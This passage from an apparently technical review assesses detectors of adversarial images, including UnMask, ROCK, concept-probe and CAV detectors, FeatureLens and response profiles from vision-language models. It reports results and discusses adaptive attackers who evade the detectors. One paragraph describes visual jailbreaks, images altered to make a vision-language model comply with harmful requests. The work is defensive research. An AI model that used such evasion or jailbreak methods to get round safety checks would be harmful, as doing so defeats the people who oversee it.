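| None | – | 94% | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| PGD, L∞ 8 | 0.950 | 85% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| PGD, L∞ 16 | 0.958 | 72% | 68% | 66% | 61% |
| PGD, L2 300 | 0.968 | 92% | 89% | 91% | 88% |
| PGD, L2 600 | 0.967 | 91% | 85% | 89% | 84% |
| MI-FGSM, L∞ 8 | 0.962 | 82% | 77% | 79% | 73% |
| MI-FGSM, L∞ 16 | 0.961 | 68% | 63% | 63% | 55% |
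| MI-FGSM, L2 300 | 0.969 | 92% | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| MI-FGSM, L2 600 | 0.967 | 91% | 85% | 89% | 84% |

The published operating point belongs to the attack with the highest AUC, although the eight AUCs are close together.

Freitas and colleagues conclude that the share of overlapping parts matters more than the number of classes. Their curves show better detection on CS5a, which has five classes, than on CS3b, which has three. In the table, accuracy is higher on CS5a for five of the eight attacks, equal for two and lower for PGD at L∞ 16. These results support their conclusion, but the two sets also contain different objects, and a bird's parts may be harder to find than a car's.

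CS5a and CS5b make a cleaner comparison because they have the same number of parts and differ only in whether the fifth class is bottles or birds. Replacing bottles with birds lowers accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, though some of this drop may occur because birds are a difficult class. A better test would keep the same photographs and classes and remove some of the shared parts from the list.

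Freitas and colleagues argue that it is enough for UnMask to perform well when classes share few parts, since confusing a car with a person often matters more than confusing a cat with a dog. They add that designers can choose the classes accordingly. In many applications, though, the task determines the classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, all with the same parts. An attacker who knew how UnMask works could also aim for a false class that shares many parts with the true one.

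### When the attack disturbs the part detector

The attacks target the classifier, but they also seem to disturb the part detector. On CS3a, MI-FGSM with an L∞ limit of 16 reduces UnMask's accuracy from 94% to 68%. The L2 attacks do much less damage, probably because they change the image less. In a 224 × 224 image, an L2 change of 600 spread evenly over all the pixel values changes each value by about 1.5, while the L∞ attack can change every value by up to 16.

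The AUC hardly falls, however, so UnMask still detects the strongest attacks although it identifies the object less reliably. This may be because the part detector misses many parts in these images. The similarity to the false class is then low, which raises an alarm, but too few parts remain to identify the true class. If so, some alarms are correct because the attack hid parts from the detector, rather than because the detected parts conflicted with the label. Counting the parts detected before and after each attack would show how often this happens.

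Alarms of this kind would be a problem on blurred or noisy benign photographs, where a part detector may also miss parts. Freitas and colleagues didn't test such photographs, and they excluded photographs that showed more than one class. Their list has about ten parts for a car and 13 for a person. If a benign photograph of a car also shows a pedestrian and the detector finds every part, the similarity to "car" is about 10/23, or 0.43, and the distance is 0.57. That is slightly larger than the distance for a bird labelled "dog". The false positive rate on ordinary street scenes is therefore likely to be higher than 9.66%.

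UnMask also recovers the correct class about 31 percentage points more often, on average, than adversarially trained classifiers. The comparison gives UnMask an advantage, because an attacker who has only the classifier has the whole adversarially trained defence but cannot see UnMask's part detector.

### Xiong's rerun

Xiong reports recovered-class accuracy for the same four class sets and attacks, using DenseNet121. All 16 PGD figures match the published ones when rounded to whole percentages. Retraining the networks would almost certainly have produced small differences, so Xiong may have used the models that Freitas and colleagues released. The match suggests that the published figures can be reproduced from the released materials, but it is weak evidence of how well a newly trained part detector would perform.

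Xiong also tried to improve the system by adding layers to the classifier to smooth its activations. Average accuracy across the four sets rose from 61.9% to 77.4% under the strongest MI-FGSM attack. But Xiong compared a modified ResNet101 with an unmodified DenseNet121, so the added layers may not account for the whole gain. Accuracy without UnMask also rose, from 7.2% to 21.2% on CS3a, so some attacks no longer fooled the classifier. The thesis has no comparable table of detection rates.

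### ROCK and attackers who know the defence

Later work shows more clearly what an informed attacker can do to a part-based system. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes ROCK, which uses parts to classify the image instead of checking another network's answer. ROCK never rejects an image, so it has no detection rate or false positive rate, but like UnMask, it depends on identifying parts correctly.

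ROCK assigns each pixel to a part or to the background, and then applies rules about which parts touch, such as "a bird's head joins its torso". For each possible class, it keeps the largest connected region of each part. A rule matches if the regions of its two parts touch. The score for class c is

S_c = Σ N_r P_r / Σ N_r,

where the upper sum covers the matching rules and the lower sum covers all rules for the class. P_r is the network's total confidence over the pixels of the two parts, and N_r is how often the link occurs in the training data. ROCK chooses the class with the highest score. A link that is often hidden in photographs counts for little, so one missing leg doesn't decide the answer.

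Unlike UnMask, ROCK treats a cat's head and a dog's head as different parts. This avoids the problem of shared parts, but the part detector then has to tell cats from dogs by their heads, which may be as difficult as classifying the whole animal.

Li and colleagues designed five attacks with full knowledge of ROCK. They also ran AutoAttack, adapted to use gradients from the strongest of the five. The table compares ROCK with an ordinary classifier built on nearly the same network.

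| Dataset | Classes | Benign accuracy (ROCK, ordinary) | Largest pixel change | Accuracy under AutoAttack (ROCK, ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Body | 2 | 100%, 99.9% | 2/255 | 43.3%, 18.7% |
| Pascal-Part-C | 10 | 80.7%, 80.0% | 1/255 | 23.3%, 3.9% |
| PartImageNet-C | 125 | 66.7%, 66.3% | 1/255 | 9.2%, 4.8% |

ROCK is more robust than the ordinary classifier on all three datasets, but the attacks in these tests could make only very small changes to the images. By comparison, the weaker L∞ attacks on UnMask allowed changes of up to 8/255.

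Li and colleagues also show how much an attacker gains from knowing about ROCK. When they used PGD to attack an ordinary ResNet-50 with changes of up to 8/255, ROCK still classified 50.0% of the resulting Pascal-Part-C images correctly. When they attacked ROCK itself, changes of 2/255 reduced its accuracy to 8.6%. Attacking a classifier with nearly the same architecture as ROCK's part detector, again at 8/255, reduced ROCK's accuracy to 29.5%. This suggests that a separate part detector should have a different architecture from the classifier it checks, though three source networks are too few to be sure.

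One of the five attacks replaces the parts that ROCK finds with those from another image, for example turning a bird's parts into a cat's. At 2/255, it reduced accuracy on Pascal-Part-C to 8.8%. This weakens the argument by Freitas and colleagues that changing all the parts at once is much harder than changing the label. An attacker would have to fool both UnMask's part detector and the classifier with the same change, which is harder, but could stop as soon as the similarity passed the threshold. Neither Freitas and colleagues nor Xiong tested UnMask against an attacker who knew about it.

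Another attack makes ROCK detect only background. This would trigger an alarm in UnMask, because an image with no detected parts has zero similarity to every class. But someone could use the attack on harmless images to flood the system with false alarms.

The attacks may still make ROCK look too robust. *PartImageNet++ Dataset (2026)* points out that ROCK's rule-matching step is not differentiable, which can stop gradient-based attacks from finding the best change. Li and colleagues addressed this with three attacks that only query the model. On Pascal-Part-C at 2/255, accuracy was 46.1% after one of these, RayS, but 8.6% after their own attacks, so the query attacks were too weak to rule out a hidden vulnerability.

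### How much the parts contribute

Li and colleagues also removed the components of ROCK one at a time. Neither AmI nor UnMask has a comparable test, in which the network stays almost the same and only the labels and rules change. These are the results for Pascal-Part-C under PGD:

| What the system uses | Benign accuracy | Changes up to 1/255 | Changes up to 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class label per image | 80.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
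| A class label for each pixel | 82.2% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| A part label for each pixel | 84.8% | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| Part labels and rules about links | 81.1% | 27.5% | 8.1% |
| The same, with rules weighted by frequency | 80.7% | 28.2% | 8.6% |

At 1/255, accuracy rises by 22.8 percentage points from the first row to the last. Labelling each pixel, without naming any parts, accounts for 9 of these points. Naming the parts adds 5, and the rules about links add another 8, though the non-differentiable step may have inflated that last gain. Weighting the rules makes little difference.

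The rules also reduce accuracy on benign images from 84.8% to 81.1%. A detector that used such rules could raise false alarms on benign photographs that fail them. Poor image quality would probably cause more. On PartImageNet-C, ROCK's accuracy falls from 66.7% to an average of 40.4% across 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

*Feature Averaging (2024)* presents theory and experiments indicating that networks learn more robust features from more detailed labels, so part labels might help even without rules. If this explains ROCK's gain, designers could get some of the benefit by training the classifier itself on parts, even if no detector later compares the parts with the label.

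Adversarial training helps much more than parts alone, and combining the two can improve accuracy further. With the strongest training method that Li and colleagues used, ROCK's accuracy on Pascal-Part-C under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 31.7%, compared with 26.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way. On PartImageNet-C, the figures are 17.3% and 11.5%.

### Labels for new classes

Li and colleagues trained a new network on each of their three datasets, so their results show that designers can rebuild the method where part labels exist, but not that a trained part detector works on another dataset. They found only two datasets with part labels for a general range of objects. From PartImageNet's 158 classes, they dropped 33 that had fewer than 100 images or unsuitable labels, such as cars with only a side mirror marked. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, a lack of part labels also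 limited ROCK and another part-based classifier to small datasets well suited to parts.

Adding a class to UnMask may require new part outlines as well as a list of the class's parts. PASCAL-Part has about 19 outlines per photograph, so at that rate 500 photographs of a new class would need nearly 10,000. Merging labels can reduce the work, since "leg" already covers several animals, but it also makes classes share more parts.

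Rules about broader categories need less detailed labels. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks (2021)* describes an earlier defence in which the user supplies logical rules linking classes to broader categories. The system enforces these rules during training, and later rejects an input if the predicted labels break them. Its designers tested it on the ANIMAL, CIFAR and PASCAL datasets. A rule such as "every dog is an animal" could expose a bus labelled "dog" if the system still recognised the bus as a vehicle. It couldn't expose a cat labelled "dog", because both are animals.

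## Measurements of concepts inside attacked networks

UnMask and ROCK each need a network trained on many outlined parts to detect them. Reading attributes from the classifier's activations, with a probe or a CAV, takes far fewer labels. But an attack may change those readings as well as the predicted class. If an attack makes the classifier label a bicycle "bird", the detector can flag it only if the probe or CAV still detects wheels.

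### Neurons that follow the false label

In an early test, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) made ten attacked versions of each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, aimed at the ten classes with the lowest predicted probability. Each perturbation was optimised to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together.

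For every neuron, they then looked at the 1% of benign images and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most. One neuron in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in benign photographs. In attacked images, it responded to many different objects, most of which the network had mislabelled as birds, but it didn't respond to real birds. A detector that relied on this neuron would find a bird's head in a photograph of a bicycle mislabelled "bird", so it would see no conflict with the label.

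Dong and colleagues scored each neuron by how closely related its preferred classes were. A low score means the neuron responds to something many classes share, such as a colour or texture, and a high score usually means it responds to an object or a part. The higher a neuron's score, the less its response to attacked images depended on what the images showed and the more it depended on their false labels. Colours and textures may therefore be more reliable to measure inside a network than heads or wheels, but they separate fewer classes.

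AmI strengthens the neurons tied to facial parts on the assumption that attacks bypass them, and these results cast doubt on that assumption. If such neurons follow the false label, strengthening them would support the wrong answer. However, Dong and colleagues studied objects, and neurons in a face-recognition network may behave differently.

### Attribute predictions on three datasets

Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, tracked whole lists of attributes instead of single neurons. They used three datasets that list attribute values for each class: CUB, Animals with Attributes 2, or AwA (50 classes, 85 attributes), and LAD (230 classes, 359 attributes).

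A learned matrix W turns the features θ(x) that a ResNet-152 classifier computes for an image x into attribute scores, θ(x)W. Training adjusts W so that the scores match the correct class's attribute list φ(y) better than any other class's, as measured by θ(x)ᵀWφ(y). This gives a second classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose list matches the scores best. On benign images, it was about as accurate as the ordinary classifier on AwA (93.8% against 93.5%) but less accurate on CUB (76.9% against 81.0%).

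Gulshad and colleagues used BIM to attack only the ordinary classifier, but the attribute scores changed too. In one example, the attributes predicted for a painted bunting changed from "red belly" and "blue head" to "white belly" and "white head", which fit the false label "herring gull". An earlier version of the work, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019), measured this over many images. For most images that the attack made the network misclassify, the attribute scores were closer to the false class's attribute list than to the true class's.

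On AwA, the attribute scores changed by less than the distance between the two classes' attribute lists, so they moved only part of the way from one class to the other. On CUB, the change was similar to that distance. Gulshad and colleagues explain that bird species share many attributes, so turning one species into another takes a large change, whereas a few attributes are enough to separate a horse from a whale.

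The way W was trained may exaggerate the shift. Every painted bunting has the same attribute list, even one whose belly is hidden behind a branch. The matrix could therefore score well by recognising the species and supplying its usual attributes, without responding to the red belly itself. If so, the predicted attributes would change almost automatically when an attack changes the predicted label. The selection of images could also exaggerate the shift. If the attribute classifier was used to decide which images counted as misclassified, their scores would be closer to a wrong class more or less by definition.

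The accuracy figures also show that the attributes often still matched the true class when the attack was weak. At the smallest attack size, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on CUB fell from 81% to 31%, while the attribute classifier's fell only about 20 percentage points, to roughly 57%. So for at least a quarter of the birds, the attributes still indicated the right species when the ordinary classifier was wrong. On AwA, the two accuracies after the attack were much closer, at about 74% and 70.5%.

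A detector could flag every image on which the two classifiers disagree, and on CUB it would catch many of these weak attacks. Its false positive rate would be the share of benign images on which the classifiers disagree. Given their accuracies, that share must be at least 4% and could be far higher.

### Why a consistency check misses these attacks

A consistency check compares the attributes found in the network's activations with those expected of the label. An attacked image passes if both the attributes and the label have moved to the false class. The painted bunting labelled "herring gull" passes because the activations now indicate a white belly and a white head, which are expected of a gull.

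An attack that moves the attribute scores only partway toward the false class can still be detected. Suppose that the lists for the true and false classes are one unit apart, and that the attack moves the scores a share s of the way to the false class's list. The scores are then 1 − s from the list for the predicted class. A detector that raises an alarm at a distance of 0.3 or more will catch an attack with s = 0.6 and miss one with s = 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch both, but it would also flag many benign images, because their scores rarely match their class's list exactly.

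Logical rules have the same weakness. In a short position paper, *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) consider the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. An attack breaks this rule only if the network still detects "red" and "octagonal" but no longer detects "stop sign". They point out that an ordinary attack may suppress "stop sign" by suppressing "red", which doesn't break the rule. An attack can also suppress "octagonal" but leave the label "stop sign" in place, so a detector that requires stop signs to be octagonal would reject a correct answer.

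An attribute detector outside the classifier avoids part of the problem. Gulshad and colleagues ran a separate network, trained on another photo collection, to locate the predicted attributes in each picture. For one attacked bird, it found the brown wing, long wing and long tail that the true and false species share, but not the multicoloured breast that only the false species has. UnMask looks for this kind of mismatch with its separate part network.

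The size of this mismatch depends on the type of attack. An untargeted attack usually changes the prediction to a similar species that shares many attributes with the true one. When Gulshad and colleagues picked the false class at random, the two species often shared few attributes, and in one example the separate network located none of the attributes predicted for the false class. These are individual examples with no detection rate, and the attack didn't target the separate network.

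### Adversarially trained networks

After adversarial training, the attributes predicted for attacked images match the true class again, at least for images that the network now classifies correctly. On AwA, at the smallest attack size, adversarial training raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy on attacked images from 70.5% to 92.2%, and the attribute classifier's by about 18 points. On CUB, the attribute classifier gained only about 7 points and remained well below its accuracy on unattacked bird images.

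This doesn't help a consistency check much. If the network labels an attacked image correctly, there is no wrong label to catch. The check has to work on the images that still fool the network, and for those, Gulshad and colleagues found that the attributes were again closer to the false class.

Dong and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They retrained their three networks on attacked images, with an added penalty for any difference between the activations of a benign image and those of its attacked copy. Neurons for parts then responded to similar things in benign and attacked images. They also calculated two ratios from the activations in the last convolutional layer:

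- The first is the average distance from an attacked image to benign images of its true class, divided by the average distance between those benign images. A value of 1 means that the attacked image fits its true class as well as a benign one does.
- The second is the average distance from the attacked image to benign images of the false class, divided by the average distance between the two classes. A value below 1 means that the attack has moved the image towards the false class.

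| Network | Distance from the true class, before and after retraining | Distance from the false class, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26, 0.99 | 0.73, 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34, 0.98 | 0.76, 0.87 |

After retraining, attacked images fit their true class about as well as benign ones do, though they remain somewhat closer to the false class than they should be. Retraining also lowered accuracy on benign images by 2 to 5 percentage points.

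But this test reused the original 500,000 attacked images, which Dong and colleagues had optimised against the networks before retraining. The retrained networks classified 41% to 46% of these images correctly, whereas accuracy under FGSM with a pixel change of 5 out of 255 was only 4% to 10%. The part neurons might not hold up nearly as well against a new attack on the retrained networks.

In one case, a retrained network kept some evidence of the true class while getting the label wrong. It classified a bulbul, a songbird, as a moving van, but one of the neurons that most influenced the answer was a neuron for birds. A person who saw this could guess that something was wrong. A few examples can't show whether this happens often enough for a detector to use.

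In *Explanations as Defense*, a set of slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Moore, Nakhleh and colleagues (2021) present preliminary results on the same question. They had expected that an attack people can't see shouldn't change the concepts that define the true class. To test this, they attacked a ResNet and trained a linear model for each concept at each layer. They then compared the linear models' outputs for images before the attack, the same images after it, and real images of the false class. For example, they compared an orange, the same orange after the attack made the network label it "lemon", and a real lemon.

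Moore and colleagues concluded that attacks on non-robust networks may be "semantic", meaning that they change meaningful concepts, and are therefore harder to detect. Their attacks were untargeted and tended to produce similar classes, which may partly explain this result. They also expected attacks on robust networks to be less semantic and easier to detect, but had not yet tested this. The attribute distances for images that still fooled adversarially trained networks suggest the opposite.

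### Changes from layer to layer

Concept measurements may depend on which layer they come from. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) attacked five ImageNet networks using 50 photographs from each of eight classes, including fire trucks, zebras and oranges. They used BIM, PGD and C&W to try to make each network classify every photograph as each of the other seven classes, which produced 42,000 attacked images. They also added a printed-style patch, designed to produce the label "banana", to all 400 photographs.

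They compared the activations of each attacked image with those of its original. The difference was small in the early layers and grew faster and faster with depth. In the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity fell to nearly 0.2 under BIM and PGD. C&W disturbed the activations less.

Mikriukov and colleagues then used matrix factorisation to find concepts in the deep layers, without naming any in advance. When they attacked images of fire trucks so that the network classified them as taxis, the concept for a windscreen was active in different areas of the image, and the concept for the lower part of the cab dropped from first to third in importance. The BIM attack produced a new concept that they couldn't interpret. These comparisons need a whole set of attacked images, so they show what attacks do to a network but can't be used to decide whether a single photograph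 has been attacked.

If attacks mainly disturb deep layers, a detector might compare readings from early and late layers. A small exploratory experiment with CLIP's image encoder and 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable supports this idea. Its linear probes learned shapes and colours from labels for individual photographs, which avoids the problem of using one attribute list per class. As repeated FGSM steps changed the classification of a lemon image to "tomato", the last layer's reading for "ovaloid" fell and its reading for "sphere" rose. The "sphere" reading stayed the same in the first and middle layers.

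However, the "sphere" probe was also less accurate in early layers. Its reading may have stayed the same there because the probe couldn't detect spheres. The colour probes worked at every layer, but in the only colour example, the attack changed the classification from lemon to "banana". Both are yellow, so the attack didn't need to change the colour reading. The experiment is too preliminary to give a detection rate. The comparison also works only if the early layers encode the attribute well, which favours simple attributes such as colour over parts such as beaks.

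### Detectors that learn what attacks change

An attack can move an image's attributes towards the false class and still leave its activations unlike those of benign images in that class. Dong and colleagues detected this by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the activations of benign training images from each class, then checking how probable an image's activations were for its predicted class. This separated attacked from benign images with an AUC of 0.817 for AlexNet, 0.847 for VGG-16 and 0.926 for ResNet-18. The method doesn't need named attributes, and it can be fitted without attacked images.

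Mikriukov and colleagues also found that attacks change the activations of different images in similar ways. They subtracted each original image's activations from those of its attacked copy and broke the differences down into a small number of directions. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the possible directions accounted for half of the variation, depending on the network and the attack. For patches on ResNet50, this was about 6 of 2,048 directions. Moving an image's activations along one or two of the most prominent directions was often enough to produce the false label.

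For a given false class, BIM, PGD and C&W shared some of these directions, whatever the original class. BIM and PGD are nearly the same algorithm, so their similarity is expected, but C&W works differently. Patches had the most distinct directions. A detector might learn the directions that lead to "taxi", for example, but it would need examples aimed at every class it protects. Mikriukov and colleagues leave detection to future work.

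Li, Tan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Adversarial Example Detection via High-Level Concept Activation Vector*, built a detector that learns from attacked images. (They are a different group from the designers of ROCK.) It works as follows:

1. Run ACE on about 60 benign photographs of a class, and train CAVs for the groups of image pieces that it finds.
2. For each image to be checked, take the class k that the network predicts and calculate TCAV's measure of reliance, S = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v_C, for each concept C. Here f(x) is the image's activations at one layer, h_k is the output for class k, and v_C is the CAV.
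3. Collect these values into a list, with 20 values per concept.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the lists for benign images from those for attacked ones.

The detector measures how strongly the network's prediction depends on each concept. It doesn't compare concepts with the label, so it can work even if the attributes match the false class, provided that benign and attacked images give different values. Nobody has to name the concepts. In benign images of bananas, the most important concepts showed the fruit, while in attacked images they showed the background.

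Li and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet classes on three networks with eight attacks. Six of the attacks, including FGSM, PGD and C&W, use the network's gradients. The other two are Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, and salt-and-pepper noise. For each class and network, they made 100 images with each attack, 800 in all, and combined them with 800 benign images.

| Network | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy for a class | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate for a class |
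|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 89.3% | 95.8% | 78.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 95.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 75.7% |
| ResNet34 | 98.0% | 91.4% | 96.1% | 82.5% |

Four earlier detectors reached between 76.8% and 92.6% on the same three networks. One of them was trained only on benign images, so its comparison with a detector trained on all eight attacks is uneven.

On GoogLeNet, detection accuracy was 100% for Siberian huskies, one of the best results, and 89.4% for stingrays, the worst. The attack changed all five of the most important concepts for huskies but only one of the five for stingrays. Li and colleagues say this fits their theory that detection works better when an attack changes more of the concepts on which the answer depends. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two classes from opposite ends of the results. Comparing the number of changed concepts with accuracy across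 all 100 classes would be a much better test.

The experiment needed 800 attacked images per class, or 80,000 for each network. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 800,000, whereas AmI was built without any. The same eight attacks supplied both the training and the test images, so the accuracy figures don't apply to attacks the detector wasn't trained on.

The test may have a more basic problem. The gradient in step 2 comes from the "husky" output when the image is a benign husky, but from the output for whichever wrong class the network predicted when the husky has been attacked. The linear classifier might therefore learn to tell the "husky" output from the others, which would separate the two groups perfectly without revealing anything about attacks. The results are consistent with this, since the averages in the table imply almost no false alarms on any of the three networks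 if half of the test images were adversarial.

A deployed detector wouldn't have this help, because the only label it has is the predicted one. If an attack made the network classify a husky as a malamute, the system would presumably choose the malamute classifier, and the gradient would come from the "malamute" output, just as it does for a benign malamute. Testing each class's classifier on images from other classes that the attack caused the network to assign to that class would show how much of the accuracy remains.

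### Manipulating the readings

None of the attackers described so far tried to control the concept readings. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, by Brown and Kvinge, shows that an attacker can interfere with them before a detector sees any input. A CAV depends on a few dozen example photographs, and faint changes to them can alter its direction. Stripes can then appear unimportant for recognising zebras, or corgis can appear important for recognising honeycombs. The altered examples also had some effect on networks other than the one used to make them.

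This threat applies to designers who collect their examples from places an attacker can reach, such as a search engine. The attacker doesn't need access to the classifier's training data. Brown and Kvinge found that adding random noise to the examples also shifted the scores. A CAV may therefore be unreliable if its example photographs differ in quality from the images the network normally receives, even if nobody has tampered with them.

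Other work examines manipulation of the attribute readings for a single input, mostly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of attributes and then choose the class from that list alone. Because the attributes determine the label, the two can't easily disagree. An attacker who changes the readings that decide the class therefore changes the label too, and the accompanying explanation still looks sensible.

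Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, reports that small changes to the attribute scores were enough to change the label in a standard model of this kind, and proposes a training method to prevent this. The evidence is preliminary because it covers 15 bird species and measures changes to the attribute scores themselves, which an attacker would have to cause by altering pixels.

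The figures for the defence are also hard to interpret. The average change needed to alter the label reportedly rises from 0.46 to over 4,200. But the model has 312 attribute scores between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model still recognises several species, some set of scores within that distance must produce a different label.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) attacks a pipeline that includes an image generator, using one of AutoAttack's PGD variants on generated bird images. It finds that the concept bottleneck model was more robust than a standard one when the attack changed the generator's internal representation of the image, but less robust when the attack changed the concepts. Neither study tests a detector, but they suggest that an attacker who knows which attributes a detector reads could change those readings directly,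 instead of attacking the label and relying on the readings to change with it.

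## Tests on new attacks, datasets and networks

Papers often call a detector general because it worked on several datasets, although the designers built a separate version for each. If three versions each reach an AUC of 0.98 on their own dataset, the method can be reused, but these results don't show how a version built on one dataset would do on another. To find that out, designers have to test it on the new data without changing it.

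A transfer test can also freeze only some of a detector's parts. A detector usually has a set of features, a small classifier that uses them, averages from benign inputs for comparison, and a threshold for raising an alarm. Keeping the classifier but choosing a new threshold makes the test easier than keeping both. An AUC usually can't show whether the old threshold still works.

### Early tests on new attacks

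In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to an image classifier and trained it on images from a single attack. The detector generalised to "similar and weaker adversaries". They also designed an attack that fooled the classifier and the detector at the same time, and a training procedure to counter it.

ML-LOO (2019) uses feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributes to the network's answer. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) cites it as an earlier study of whether a detector generalises from one type of attack to another.

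Such results can depend heavily on the attack used for training. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) reports an average AUC above 0.98 on unseen attacks for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But when the detector was trained on EAD, a relative of C&W, and tested on AutoAttack, its performance fell below 50%. Training on PGD or on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, worked much better.

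AmI and UnMask avoid this choice because their designers used no attacked images to build them, unlike the CAV-based detector in the previous section.

### FeatureLens and image statistics

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, describe a detector that never looks inside the protected network. It calculates 51 numbers from the image and passes them to a small classifier:

- Nine describe spatial frequencies, such as the share of the image's energy in fine detail.
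- Thirty-nine describe how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel and in which directions.
- One measures the density of edges, and another the average response to a set of texture filters.
- One measures how far the image is from a reference set of normal images.

Every number has a definition, and Yang and colleagues can show which ones influence the decision most. These include the share of energy at middle frequencies and one of the 36 bins that record edge directions. An engineer could trace an alarm back to these image statistics, but nobody can look at a photograph and judge whether it has too much middle-frequency energy in the way that they can check for a beak.

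Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that attacked and benign images are linearly separable in these features. The proof uses the difference between one image and its attacked copy to construct a boundary between them. Any two different points can be separated this way, but each pair gets its own boundary, and a detector needs a single boundary that works for all images. The support for FeatureLens therefore has to come from the experiments.

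The tests used three attacks (FGSM, PGD and C&W) and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images, with 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 benign images for each. Yang and colleagues tried three small classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network (MLP), and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. When training and test images came from the same attack, XGBoost classified at least 99.5% of the test images correctly. The next table gives average accuracy after training on one attack and testing on the others.

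| Attack used for training | SVM | MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.6% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| PGD | 97.3% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| C&W | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| DAmageNet | 97.9% | 93.8% | 98.1% |

Yang and colleagues call XGBoost the best of the three classifiers, with an average accuracy of 95.22%. But the SVM's four averages have a mean of about 96.9%, so XGBoost leads only in AUC. Each average includes a test on a mixture of all four attacks, one of which was used to train the detector. Yang and colleagues say that they kept DAmageNet for testing only, but this conflicts with the last row of their results.

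The individual results show why AUC isn't enough. After training on C&W, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.993 on DAmageNet but an accuracy of only 89.8%. Its scores still separated nearly all the adversarial images from the benign ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Someone using FeatureLens against an unknown attack would have no examples to correct the threshold with.

Another test used visual jailbreaks, which are images altered so that a vision-language model complies with a harmful request. Detection accuracy rose from 86.8% for changes of up to 16/255 to 98.2% for unlimited changes. Yang and colleagues divided these images into training and test sets but also say they used an already trained detector, so it isn't clear whether the detector had been trained on this attack.

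In all these experiments, only the attack changed. The main tests do not include running FeatureLens on a second dataset without retraining, or an attacker who knows about the detector. FeatureLens could well do worse on a new dataset, because frequency statistics depend on an image's resolution and compression as well as on attacks. A detector trained on sharp photographs might flag images from a noisy camera as adversarial.

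### Response profiles from a vision-language model

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, come closer to using attributes. Their detector protects CLIP-style models and works as follows:

1. Compare the image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. This gives 70 similarity scores.
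2. For each category, calculate the total of the positive scores, the average, the spread and the highest score, which makes 28 numbers.
3. Add 15 numbers that describe the whole pattern. They include the entropy across categories, how far related prompts disagree, the distance from typical benign scores, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast.
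4. Pass all 43 numbers to a small neural network that gives the image a score.

The categories are easy to understand, but the profile as a whole is harder to read. For one benign picture of a ship, the entropy across the seven categories was 1.923, close to the maximum of ln 7 (about 1.946) for a perfectly even spread. So the category totals hardly mark the picture as a vehicle, and a person who saw only those totals would probably not guess that it showed a ship. The detector learns which patterns of scores tend to accompany attacks. It doesn't check whether "vehicle" fits the predicted label, whereas UnMask does make that kind of check with parts.

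Vashagh and Razavi-Far used CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, three collections of small everyday photographs, with three versions of the image encoder. They trained detectors on PGD images and tested them on four other attacks without retraining. Each cell below gives two AUCs averaged over the encoders, one for a detector trained on the attack in that row and one for a detector trained on PGD.

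| Attack in the test | CIFAR-10 (same attack, PGD) | STL-10 (same attack, PGD) | Tiny-ImageNet (same attack, PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.991, 0.932 | 0.985, 0.942 | 0.969, 0.960 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.983, 0.942 | 0.969, 0.939 | 0.981, 0.971 |
| Flow | 0.999, 0.945 | 0.995, 0.914 | 0.994, 0.927 |
| AutoAttack | 0.988, 0.973 | 0.994, 0.966 | 0.969, 0.965 |

The flow attack causes the largest losses. It moves pixels instead of changing their values, so it has the least in common with PGD. AutoAttack causes the smallest losses, but two of its four components are versions of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced AutoAttack with a 20-step iterative attack, so the result there provides little evidence about a new kind of attack.

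A much simpler detector, which uses only the model's confidence in its top answer, sometimes did just as well. On Tiny-ImageNet with the ViT-B/16 encoder, it beat the PGD-trained profile detector on all four attacks. On STL-10, however, its AUC was as low as 0.583 for the C&W attack. The main advantage of response profiles is therefore their more consistent performance across datasets.

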